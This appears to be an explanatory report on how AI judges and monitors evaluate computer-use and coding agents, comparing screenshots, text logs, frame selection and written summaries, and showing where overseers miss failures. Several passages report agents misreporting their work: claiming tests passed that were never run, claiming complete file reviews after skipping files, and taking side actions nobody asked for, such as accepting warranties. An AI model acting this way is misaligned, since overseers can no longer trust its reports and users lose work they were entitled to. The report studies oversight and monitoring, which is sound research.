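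A judge can get most of this benefit with eight frames instead of 48. With GPT-5 mini, accuracy was 83.8% with one frame, 89.6% with eight and 90.8% with 48. But these episodes are short, and only 12 of the 931 have more than 48 frames. Long episodes are a harder problem because someone has to choose which frames to keep.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of frames while keeping the total number of pixels constant:

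| Frames and resolution | Qwen2.5-VL accuracy | GPT-5 mini accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 frames at 1/4 resolution | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| Up to 48 frames at 1/16 resolution | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| Up to 192 frames at 1/64 resolution | 82.5% | 86.7% |

They conclude that fewer, sharper screenshots are better than many blurred ones. But few episodes have more than 48 frames, so the last setting mostly showed the judge the same frames as the second, only less sharply. The drop of 3 to 4 points is therefore better evidence that blurring hurts than that extra frames do.

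### Does text add anything to the pictures?

Adding interface trees to screenshots barely changed accuracy on phones. With three full-resolution screenshots, the trees raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 84.0% to 84.3% and lowered GPT-5 mini's from 87.3% to 86.9%. Much of the text in a phone app's tree is also legible on the screen, so a model that reads images well may gain little from the tree.

Trees can also be long and slow to generate. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how quickly desktop agents work, found that a tree can add thousands of tokens (the units of text a model processes) to the prompt at every step. Trees took especially long to generate for office programs, which have many elements on the screen.

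Text alone can still support good judgments if it covers the whole episode. The judge that Wang and colleagues adapted from the AndroidArena benchmark reads a list, in order, of the agent's actions and the interface elements at each step. It uses screenshots only when an episode has no text record.

| Judge model | AndroidArena judge (mainly text) | Simple judge (up to 48 screenshots) |
|---|---|---|
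| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.2% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 86.0% |

With Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.6V, the gap is small enough to be due to chance. It is real but modest with GPT-5 mini and Gemini, and large only with Claude, which rejected a third of successful episodes when it judged mainly from text. On the AndroidLab tasks, which are short and full of text, the AndroidArena judge was the best of the six designs with three of the five models. But text didn't save money, since with GPT-5 mini this judge used 8,500 tokens per episode, compared with 3,500 for the one that read screenshots.

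With GPT-5 mini as the model for both, the mainly textual judge, which had a written record of every step, scored 4.4 points higher than the simple judge given only the final screenshot. The written record apparently helped more than the screenshot, but the two judges also had different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

### Making the judge write down what it sees

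A judge can receive the right screenshot and still overlook the detail that matters. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, try to prevent this by separating looking from deciding. Their judge works in three steps:

1. It goes through the screenshots and writes down the visible text, along with icons, badges, colours and the contents of pictures. It may not yet consider whether the agent succeeded.
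2. It matches each claim in the agent's final answer, and each fact that people said the agent had to check, to entries in this record.
3. It decides which claims and checks the matched entries support. It may not use general knowledge or the agent's reasoning as evidence about the website.

The last rule addresses the mistakes Lù and colleagues found, where judges accepted the agent's account. It also catches plausible answers that the agent never verified. In one episode, a user with no technical background wanted a beginner's certificate in data analytics. The agent stayed on Coursera's home page, waited, then recommended a real certificate and described its curriculum in detail. Nothing it had seen supported the description or the claim that the course suited beginners.

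The benchmark has 220 tasks on English and Korean websites. An agent based on Gemini gave an apparently successful answer in 83.2% of its episodes, but the judge found full support for the answer in only 48.6% of all episodes. In another 12.7%, the agent had never seen some of the required evidence, and in 21.8% it had seen the evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed. Three people reviewed the 27 episodes in which the judge said required evidence was missing, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. They didn't review the episodes the judge had passed.

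To test the extraction step, Nam and colleagues compared their judge with versions that looked at screenshots directly, using the same model and the same episodes. The percentages show how often each version agreed with human labels:

| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted record | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
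| Eight screenshots at a time, plus earlier extracted text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

These gaps are much larger than any difference between trees and screenshots in the other studies. But the judge chose among four labels, for failure, missing evidence, overclaiming and full support, so the scores aren't comparable with accuracy on a pass-or-fail verdict. The sample of 126 episodes is also modest once split three ways.

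Much of the gain, perhaps most of it, may come from inspecting every screenshot carefully, so the results don't show that text is better than screenshots. The extracted record was itself made from screenshots, and the extraction step could process each one in detail, while the other versions had to shrink them or process a few at a time.

Extraction can also lose details that a verdict depends on. One agent recommended a table partly for its round top and slim legs, which were visible in the product photo. The extracted record didn't mention them, so the judge and two others built on different models wrongly treated the answer as unsupported. Agreement with people was accordingly lowest on visual tasks, at 86%, compared with 95% and 93% on the other two types.

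*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, instead instructs its judge to treat the log of messages, actions and tool outputs as the primary evidence and to use screenshots mainly for details the text can't establish. But the log includes the agent's own messages, which can contain the kind of false account that misled the GPT-4o judge.

### When does the format matter?

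Changing the model often makes more difference than changing the format. One of the six designs that Wang and colleagues tested, from SPA-Bench, shows the judge every screenshot with the agent's taps marked. Its accuracy ranged from 80.1% with Qwen2.5-VL to 90.6% with GPT-5 mini. Across all six designs, the choice of design explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model explained 21%. Without the two weakest designs, the choice of design explained 11% and the choice of model 49%. The second comparison is less fair because it drops designs for doing badly, but it is the relevant one for someone choosing among reasonable designs.

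Different models also make different kinds of mistakes when shown the same evidence. With GPT-5 mini, nearly all the older designs misjudged the same 48 episodes, and 30 of those errors were false alarms. With Qwen2.5-VL, the number rose to 78, of which 71 were missed failures. Qwen often accepted work that was incomplete or ignored a condition, such as opening a parking lot on the map when the user had asked for the nearest one. A company worried about missed failures would probably gain more from replacing Qwen than from giving it another view of the screen.

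The number of frames matters most when the evidence appears partway through an episode and then leaves the screen. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) is consistent with this. On 296 phone episodes, its best judge used the full history of screens and actions, and agreed with human labels on 90% of English tasks and 89% of Chinese ones.

The choice of format matters when only one contains the fact that decides the judgment. A judge needs screenshots to see pictures and positions on a page, and a text tree to see exact values and fields outside the visible area. For most tasks, either format seems to contain enough information. *RiOSWorld* (2025) tested a judge of desktop agents' risky behaviour with and without screenshots, and found little difference overall. The exceptions were office software, where the interface is complex, and account tasks, where the judge used the images to check where the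 agent meant to click and type.

Neither format is enough to confirm some successes. One agent added a list of songs to a phone's playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue. It had done what the user asked, but none of its screenshots showed the songs in the queue. Most of the judges that Wang and colleagues tested with GPT-5 mini or Qwen2.5-VL rejected the episode.

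## Which failures are missed when a long episode is shortened?

A model can take in only a limited amount of input at once, and it may overlook details well before it reaches that limit. The desktop episodes in *AgentHorizon* had a median of 121 steps, with a screenshot for each, so a judge of similar episodes will often see only part of each one. How that part is chosen determines which failures the judge could catch.

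### Four ways to choose the screenshots

The simplest way to shorten an episode is to keep only the end. One older judge, Autonomous Evaluation, is given only the final screenshot. WebVoyager's judge is given every screenshot if they fit, and otherwise only the last ones (30 by default). This approach tends to hide early mistakes. If an agent picks the wrong departure date on the first page of a booking site and the last pages show only seats and prices, every screenshot the judge is given looks correct.

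Evenly spaced screenshots cover the whole episode but can miss brief events. Suppose an error message appears in one of 121 screenshots. A judge that gets eight evenly spaced screenshots has about a 7% chance of receiving it, and one that gets 48 has about a 40% chance. Eight screenshots were nearly as good as 48 on the phone tasks described earlier, but those episodes were short.

Another option is to have a model rate how relevant each screenshot is to the task and keep the highest-rated ones. This can preserve a brief error message, but it is likely to drop screenshots of things the user never asked about. A page offering an extended warranty doesn't look relevant to buying a kettle, even if the agent accepted the offer. The top-rated screenshots may also all show the same part of the task.

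Choosing screenshots separately for each requirement prevents that crowding, but it still omits the warranty and anything else that isn't in the list of requirements.

These losses follow from how the rules work. Experiments on these rules mostly report overall agreement or error rates, not which types of failure each rule missed.

### How WebJudge picks its evidence

WebJudge, which *An Illusion of Progress?* introduced together with a benchmark called Online-Mind2Web, selects screenshots by their relevance to the task. It has three steps:

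1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search.
2. The model describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those at or above a threshold.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full action log, then decides whether the agent succeeded.

The researchers ran six web agents on 300 tasks, and at least two people labelled each episode. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels, on average and for OpenAI's Operator, whose episodes often exceed 100 screenshots.

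| Judge | Screenshots it sees | Average, GPT-4o | Average, o4-mini | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | Final one | 79.4% | 79.5% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last ones | 73.9% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| WebJudge | Most relevant | 83.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 83.7% |

As Operator's episodes got longer, both older judges agreed with people much less often, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. The paper's explanation is that one older judge misses the intermediate steps and the other gets too many screenshots.

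That is probably only part of the explanation. Operator took nearly twice as many steps on tasks it failed as on tasks it completed, so its long episodes include more failures. A judge that too readily judges episodes successful will be wrong more often on those episodes, even if length itself doesn't affect its judgment. WebVoyager's judge has this bias, which the paper attributes mainly to false claims in the agents' final answers. WebJudge isn't shown those answers, and some of its lead may come from that.

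Rating each screenshot takes a separate request, which is expensive for an agent like Operator. WebJudge-7B uses a small trained model for that step and needs only two requests to a large one. Its average agreement was 87.0%, so the cheaper selection didn't reduce accuracy.

### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier, from Rosset and colleagues, selects screenshots for each requirement. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

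1. Write a list of requirements from the task alone, without seeing the episode, and assign points to each.
2. Score the requirements using only the action log.
3. Rate every screenshot against every requirement, which produces a table.
4. For each requirement, keep the screenshots with the highest ratings, for example the top five.
5. Extract the evidence from those screenshots, and drop any conditional requirement whose condition didn't arise.
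6. Score the requirements again, with the screenshots overriding the agent's claims.
7. Go through the episode separately, looking for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
8. Decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

In this invented example of the table, a user asks for the cheapest black kettle, delivered to their office. The agent buys the right kettle but also accepts a warranty and has everything sent to the user's home. For comparison, the third column shows a single rating for the whole task.

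| Screenshot | What it shows | Whole task | Cheapest black kettle | Delivery to office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search results sorted by price | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Page for the kettle | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | Warranty offer, accepted | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Delivery page, home address selected | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | Order confirmation without an address | 6 | 6 | 2 |

If the judge has room for two screenshots, choosing them by whole-task ratings gives 1 and 2, and the purchase looks fine. Choosing the best screenshot for each requirement gives 1 and 4, which show that the address is wrong. Neither method includes screenshot 3, so the judge needs the separate search for side effects to catch the warranty.

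Real episodes can have a similar pattern. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. Screenshot 9 had the best evidence of the magazine's choice, and the last four screenshots were rated 0 for that requirement. A judge who saw only those four couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen the right product.

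The search for side effects found an agent that was asked only to compare two shops' delivery terms for a coolant sensor but also added the sensor to the cart. A list of requirements written beforehand is unlikely to rule out every such action.

The verifier can still lose evidence. If a requirement has a screenshot rated above 7, the verifier may ignore earlier ones rated below 5, and it settles ties in favour of the later screenshot. Favouring later screenshots makes sense when the latest page shows the current state, but the verifier would miss an early error message that was rated too low. The method also needs many requests. A typical episode with 47 screenshots and three requirements took 65 requests, 47 of them to rate the screenshots.

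### How many failures does each judge miss?

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, their collection of web episodes with human labels for both process and outcome. All the episodes come from a small agent called Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and outside annotators labelled another 106 from Online-Mind2Web. These are the error rates for outcomes:

| Judge | Model | In-house set: missed failures | In-house set: false alarms | Online-Mind2Web set: missed failures | Online-Mind2Web set: false alarms |
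|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With their original models, WebVoyager's judge missed at least 45% of failures and WebJudge at least 22%, while the Universal Verifier missed 1% to 8%. But the verifier also had a newer model. When Rosset and colleagues ran it with older models on the in-house set, it missed 36% of failures with GPT-4o and 15% with o4-mini, and its false alarm rates were 12% and 25%. Using the same model, it still missed fewer failures and raised fewer false alarms than WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) and WebJudge (o4-mini). So the verifier's design helps, but its low rate of missed failures also depends on the model.

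The published comparisons don't show how much the selection of screenshots contributes to the improvement in kappa, because none of them changes only that. Rosset and colleagues estimate that writing better requirements alone produced about half of the improvement. Early versions wrote and scored the requirements in one request, and the model tended to write ones that the agent had already met. Some lists also included requirements the user hadn't set. When a user wanted a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, one list also required ticket prices and web links, so a good episode scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With a corrected list, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. The verifier also sees both the action log and the final answer, while each of the other two judges lacks one of them.

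The labels probably favour the verifier too. Its developers used the in-house set to refine it over 32 experiments. For the Online-Mind2Web set, the table uses the labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. Reading these led them to reverse 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all to failure. Measured against their original verdicts, the verifier missed 5% of failures but rejected 62% of successes. Its rate of missed failures is therefore low under either set of labels, but its false alarm rate could be about a third or nearly two thirds, depending on which verdicts were right.

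One annotator described a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator had access to the whole episode and accepted the agent's choice because the agent had set the right filters. The annotator didn't notice a cheaper car in the filtered results until the verifier flagged it.

### Do judges find fewer errors in longer text logs?

Text logs can also be too long for a judge to read. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 logs in which experts had marked 841 errors, and asked eight models to name the type and location of each error. The logs averaged roughly 290,000 tokens for research questions and 620,000 for coding tasks. Three models couldn't process the coding logs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research logs and 5% on the coding logs when both type and location had to be right. Models tended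 to locate errors less accurately in longer logs, with a moderate correlation of −0.38 between length and accuracy.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied the narrower problem of whether a judge can name the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed tasks on which several agents worked together. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), logs in one of the dataset's two groups have at most ten steps, while those in the other average 52 and reach 130.

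Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table averages results from runs in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the original task and runs in which it wasn't.

| Way of reading | Short logs: exact step | Longer logs: exact step | Longer logs: within five steps | Longer logs: right agent |
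|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% | not reported | 12% |
| Whole log | 13% | 4% | 43% | 54% |
| Repeated halving | 20% | 7% | 36% | 44% |
| Step by step | 20% | 8% | 34% | 34% |

Reading step by step was better for finding the exact step, and reading the whole log was better for finding the right agent and the right part of the log. When the judge combined the two, reading the whole log to identify the agent and then going through only that agent's steps, it found the exact step in 12% of the longer logs. This took about 149,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for one reading of the whole log.

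Zhang and colleagues also split the longer logs into five groups by length, and accuracy at finding the exact step fell to nearly zero in the longest group. Some drop is expected, because a random guess is right one time in ten on a ten-step log and one time in a hundred on a hundred-step log. Compared with guessing, reading step by step did better on the longer logs. The five groups contain only 58 logs in total, so the near-zero scores are weak evidence of how length affects the judge.

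### Is an early fault harder to find?

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 human-annotated failed episodes that average 156 steps. The judge had to find the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. At step 73 of one episode, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly hotel price for the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but did not correct the hotel price.

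Half of the faults had at least 48 steps after them, and more than a quarter had over 100. Accuracy didn't consistently decline as the distance from the fault to the end grew. All six methods in the study did best on the shortest group of logs, but their accuracy didn't fall steadily across the longer groups. The mix of tasks differed between the groups, which could hide an effect. Still, the results suggest that a fault's early position matters most when the judge isn't shown the early steps.

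A judge with the complete log may still have to connect two distant parts of it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives an example of a decision that looks wrong only in light of a condition at the very beginning of the task. A judge that was not shown the condition, or has forgotten it, could see the faulty step and miss the fault.

The advantage of reading step by step didn't carry over to these longer logs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in 7.6% of episodes when it read the whole log and in 5.3% when it read step by step. On a smaller sample of 200 episodes, four of five models did better with the whole log, though most of the gaps were small. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found the exact step in 17.0% of episodes with the whole log and 13.0% step by step.

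The most accurate method in *LongRCA Bench* was closer to the Universal Verifier's way of choosing screenshots. It picked out suspicious steps from summaries of each part of the log, then went back to the original text of those steps and of the instructions that led to them. This raised accuracy to 24.1%. Even when the evidence included the right step, the judge sometimes blamed another. When two human annotators worked on the same episode, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, so the scores partly reflect disagreement over where a failure begins.

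### When the judge stops looking too soon

A judge can also shorten an episode by choosing which parts to read. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) let judges do this in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. On the TRAIL logs, which have a median length of 100,000 tokens by the paper's count, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 20,000 tokens before giving its first diagnosis. When judges had to identify both the type and the location of an error, it scored 13.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 14.3%, no clear improvement on the best models of 2025.

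Raj and colleagues think judges settle on a plausible fault early and leave the rest unread. To test this, they asked the judge three more times either to reconsider its answer or to look for unexamined evidence that might challenge it. On a new set of 50 failures with a median length of 286,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 at first (on a scale where 1 is perfect), 0.48 after reconsidering and 0.61 after searching. Either request raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.36 to 0.57.

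The extra search didn't always help. Opus 4.8's scores fell as logs grew, and searching further made no difference on the longest third of the new set. On the short Who&When logs, where the judge had usually read everything the first time, further questioning lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.52 to 0.44. The judge apparently treated the repeated questions as a sign that its answer was wrong.

### How later steps change the verdict on an action

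An overseer who reads step by step, or approves actions during a run, judges each action before seeing its consequences. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by asking six models whether particular actions in a text-based household game had helped achieve the goal. The models saw either the episode up to the action being judged or the whole episode, without the label saying whether it had succeeded.

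In one episode, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug there cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. The table shows scores from JEV, a model that returns a number from 0 to 1 instead of written text:

| Action | Episode up to the action | Plus the action's immediate result | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an earlier look around | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
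| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

At first, JEV gave a high score to the mistake of putting the cold mug in the cabinet and low scores to the steps needed to heat it. Showing JEV the immediate result made the scores worse, because the mug was now in the cabinet as the user had asked. Adding the later steps largely corrected the scores, but even with the whole episode, JEV rated putting the cold mug away above going to the microwave.

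The pattern was similar in other episodes. When the researchers ranked each episode's actions by JEV's scores, an action moved an average of 1.95 places once its immediate result was visible, and 3.30 places once the whole episode was visible. In the same runs, all successful, they also looked at the actions agents took when they could either finish an easy part of the task or do what had to come first. All six models gave these actions higher average scores when they could see the whole episode, and JEV's average rose from 0.41 to 0.59.

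Seeing a successful ending could lead a judge to approve of everything before it, and the wording of the question affects this. With the whole episode visible, when JEV was asked whether an action had helped, it scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When it was asked whether the task would succeed after the action, the difference was only 0.05.

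The episodes had at most 30 actions, so a judge could easily read them in full. A shortened view of an episode with several hundred steps may leave out the later action that reveals an earlier mistake.

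## What do written summaries of an episode leave out?

A written summary replaces the original screenshots or log entries with a description, whereas a shortened view still consists of the originals. An overseer who reads only the summary depends on what its writer noticed and chose to include. The summary can also describe things that never happened.

Sometimes the agent summarises its own work in its final answer. A second model can also describe each step of the episode for a judge. A company that monitors very large numbers of episodes may have a model summarise each one and then summarise the summaries, so that a human analyst can review hundreds at once.

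### How much of the log does an agent's own account mention?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's stated plan, action log and final answer.

Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that the final answer doesn't mention. A language model split each final answer into claims, and fixed rules or the model then matched each claim to at most one action:

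omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim matches) / (all actions in the log)

Omission averaged 90.6% over 5,115 sessions, so final answers mentioned about one action in eleven.

The counting rule explains much of this, because each claim can match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median final answer made four claims, which can match at most 7% of 59 actions. An accurate claim that the agent updated twelve files still counts as only one match.

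An action left out of a summary may not be important. An agent may open 30 files to find the one that needs changing, and few developers want a summary to mention the other 29. The omission rate counts an unreported file search the same as an unreported deletion. About 0.3% of the logged actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions, but the study doesn't give a separate omission rate for them.

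The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the final answer. A model again acted as the reader and listed the actions that the final answer implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. The score is twice the number of correct entries, divided by the combined length of the list and the log. It averaged 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log. A short list limits this score too. If the list has four entries and the log has 59 actions, the score is only 8/63, or 0.13, even when all four entries are correct. A correct entry also gives only the type of action, so it might show that the agent wrote to a file, but not which file or what it wrote.

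According to the abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. But in the paper's regression, the omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is too small to help an overseer identify those sessions.

### Does the account follow the plan or the work?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether final answers describe what agents had planned instead of what they did. They turned the plan, the log and the final answer into sequences of the six action types, then calculated what they call repair:

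repair = (share of the final answer's sequence found in order in the plan) − (share found in order in the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits twice but never runs the tests, then tells the user that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both actions in the final answer appear in the plan (a score of 1), but only one appears in the log (0.5), so repair is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.

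Across 2,327 sessions, median repair was exactly zero, so final answers didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose as the work departed from the plan (correlation 0.55). When agents had mostly abandoned their plans, their final answers tended to look more like the plan than the log.

Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. Repair can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when the log contains every planned step in the planned order, anything in the final answer that matches the plan also matches the log. The drift may still be real, but the correlation probably exaggerates it. The sequences record only types of action, so the drift doesn't prove that any particular statement was false.

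The measure meant to count unsupported claims failed a check by hand. A model had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by the log, and a person then labelled 99 of the claims without seeing the model's labels. They agreed on only 56%, with a kappa of 0.185. The model labelled 67% of these claims as supported, and the person labelled 36% as supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall result that 35.3% of claims lacked support. One claim the person rejected was "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched the test files but never run them.

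### When do the gaps and errors matter?

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the claims in 435 of the agents' accounts from the same collection of sessions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the accounts.

The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing much of it. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done". But it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked, so the pull request still lacked the changes. An overseer would need the branch name to notice the mistake, and that is the kind of detail a short account leaves out.

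A summary can also leave out the fact that the agent skipped some of the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects and report how they had scoped the review. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it.

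| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 213 | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because they often admitted this in a task whose defects were hard to find. But their users at least knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

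These rates don't apply to agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The tasks do show that leaving one sentence out of a summary can matter far more than leaving out dozens of file searches.

Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of files opened, but it didn't make the agents more candid in their final answers about what was left to review. In 83% to 100% of the delegated reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agent didn't disclose that the review was incomplete.

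A judge given both the log and the agent's account may not compare them. Advani found that judges with the full transcript rated an episode 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, if it contained confident wording such as "successfully". This happened whether or not the agent had succeeded.

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each account with the preceding log and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of the faithful ones. They then built a detector by instructing the same model to identify each claim and compare it with the log, guided by the kinds of error they had found. The detector caught 87% and wrongly flagged 2%. Both versions had the same evidence, so the gain came from the instructions, as did some of the gain at Mohammadi's support desk. No version was tested without the log, so the study doesn't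 measure how much the log helped.

### What if a second model describes each step?

A separate model has no work of its own to defend, and it can describe what changed on the screen instead of relying on the agent's account. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, use such descriptions, which they call behaviour narratives, to choose the best of several attempts at the same desktop task:

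1. For each action, a model receives the screenshot from before it, the action itself and a screenshot taken three seconds afterwards.
2. If the action used the mouse, a marker on the first screenshot shows where the pointer acted, and the model also gets an enlarged view of that area afterwards.
3. The model writes down what the action changed.
4. A judge receives these descriptions for every attempt, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and picks one attempt.

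The before-and-after pair can reveal that a click on "Save" did nothing, even if the agent believed that it had saved the file.

To test the narratives, the researchers had an agent running on GPT-5 Mini attempt 361 tasks ten times each. They changed only the form in which the judge received the attempts:

| What the judge received | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|
| Behaviour narratives | 60.2% |
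| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A summary of the whole attempt in three to six sentences | 55.0% |

A single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time, so every form of evidence helped. Narratives beat captions by about 12 tasks. Describing changes may well be better than describing each screen separately, but one experiment with a gap that small is modest evidence.

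The screenshot condition also gave the judge much less than a full record. The judge could accept only 50 screenshots, five for each of the ten attempts, while the narratives covered every step. The experiment therefore can't show whether narratives preserve enough information to replace the full episode.

The quality of the judge mattered more than the quality of the narratives. In a separate test, an agent running on a small open model, Qwen3-VL, solved 33.3% of tasks on average. The researchers then used either that model or GPT-5 to write the narratives and to judge them:

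| | Qwen3-VL judges | GPT-5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL writes the narratives | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 writes the narratives | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Replacing the judge added 7 to 9 points, while replacing the writer added only 2 to 4. So even the smaller model's narratives contained useful evidence that the model did not use when it was the judge.

On 159 tasks, some of a GPT-5 agent's attempts succeeded and others failed, so the judge's choice mattered. The judge picked a successful attempt in 78.4% of these tasks, according to the benchmark's automatic checks. The researchers inspected the 35 apparent mistakes and decided that only 12 were real, which raised the accuracy to 92.8%. They didn't recheck the choices that the automatic checks had approved, so 92.8% may be too high.

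False narratives caused 8 of the 12 remaining errors. In one, a user wanted a photo to look more vivid. The agent set the vibrancy to −17, but the model that wrote the narrative missed the minus sign and reported an increase to 17. Enlarging the area around the pointer helped little with such small details.

The other four errors came from attempts in which the agent could hand work to a program that wrote and ran code. When the code did the whole job in one step, the narrative was short. The judge sometimes preferred a failed attempt in which the agent didn't notice the code's changes and overwrote them by hand, because the narrative of that attempt was longer and more plausible.

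These results are about choosing between attempts, which is easier in one respect than judging a single episode. A judge can pick the right attempt because it looks better than the others, without knowing whether it is good enough to accept.

Other systems have since used similar narratives on single episodes. The checker in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) approves or rejects each action after reading descriptions of the earlier ones, which replace the old screenshots. This saves a lot of computation, but if a description is wrong, the checker no longer has the screenshot to correct it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour that users never asked for, treats such mistakes as a separate type of evaluation error. Its reviewers must check that each action the evaluator described really happened, rather than assume the summary is accurate.

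### Summarising hundreds of episodes for an analyst

Some harm is visible only across many episodes. One click on a website button could be part of an ordinary test, but thousands could be advertising fraud. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns among people who use its models to operate computers.

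One model call summarizes what the user wanted and what happened in each interaction, reducing what can be hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. Another call combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that describes possible harms and cites particular interactions. The model also rates the level of harm, which determines what human analysts review. It was told to flag obvious harm even if no rule described it, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives that the written list hadn't covered.

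Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These figures include summaries with minor deficiencies. They are also averages over a varied sample, so they don't measure how often a summary leaves out the one harmful step in an otherwise ordinary session.

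The analysts' procedure might not uncover such omissions either. An analyst first read the combined report, then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others only if the report suggested a violation. If the summaries had left out the harmful step, the analyst would have had no reason to look further. Sumers and colleagues did measure the precision and recall of the harm levels, but against judgments that analysts had reached in this way.

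### Do overseers miss more with summaries than with full logs?

No published experiment seems to have compared how many failures overseers miss when they read summaries and when they read full logs of the same episodes. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, where they asked agents to carry out 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall. A Claude 4 Sonnet monitor that followed the actions and reasoning of an agent running on the same model detected 77% of the tasks. Two-stage summaries modelled on Anthropic's method improved detection by up to 13%.

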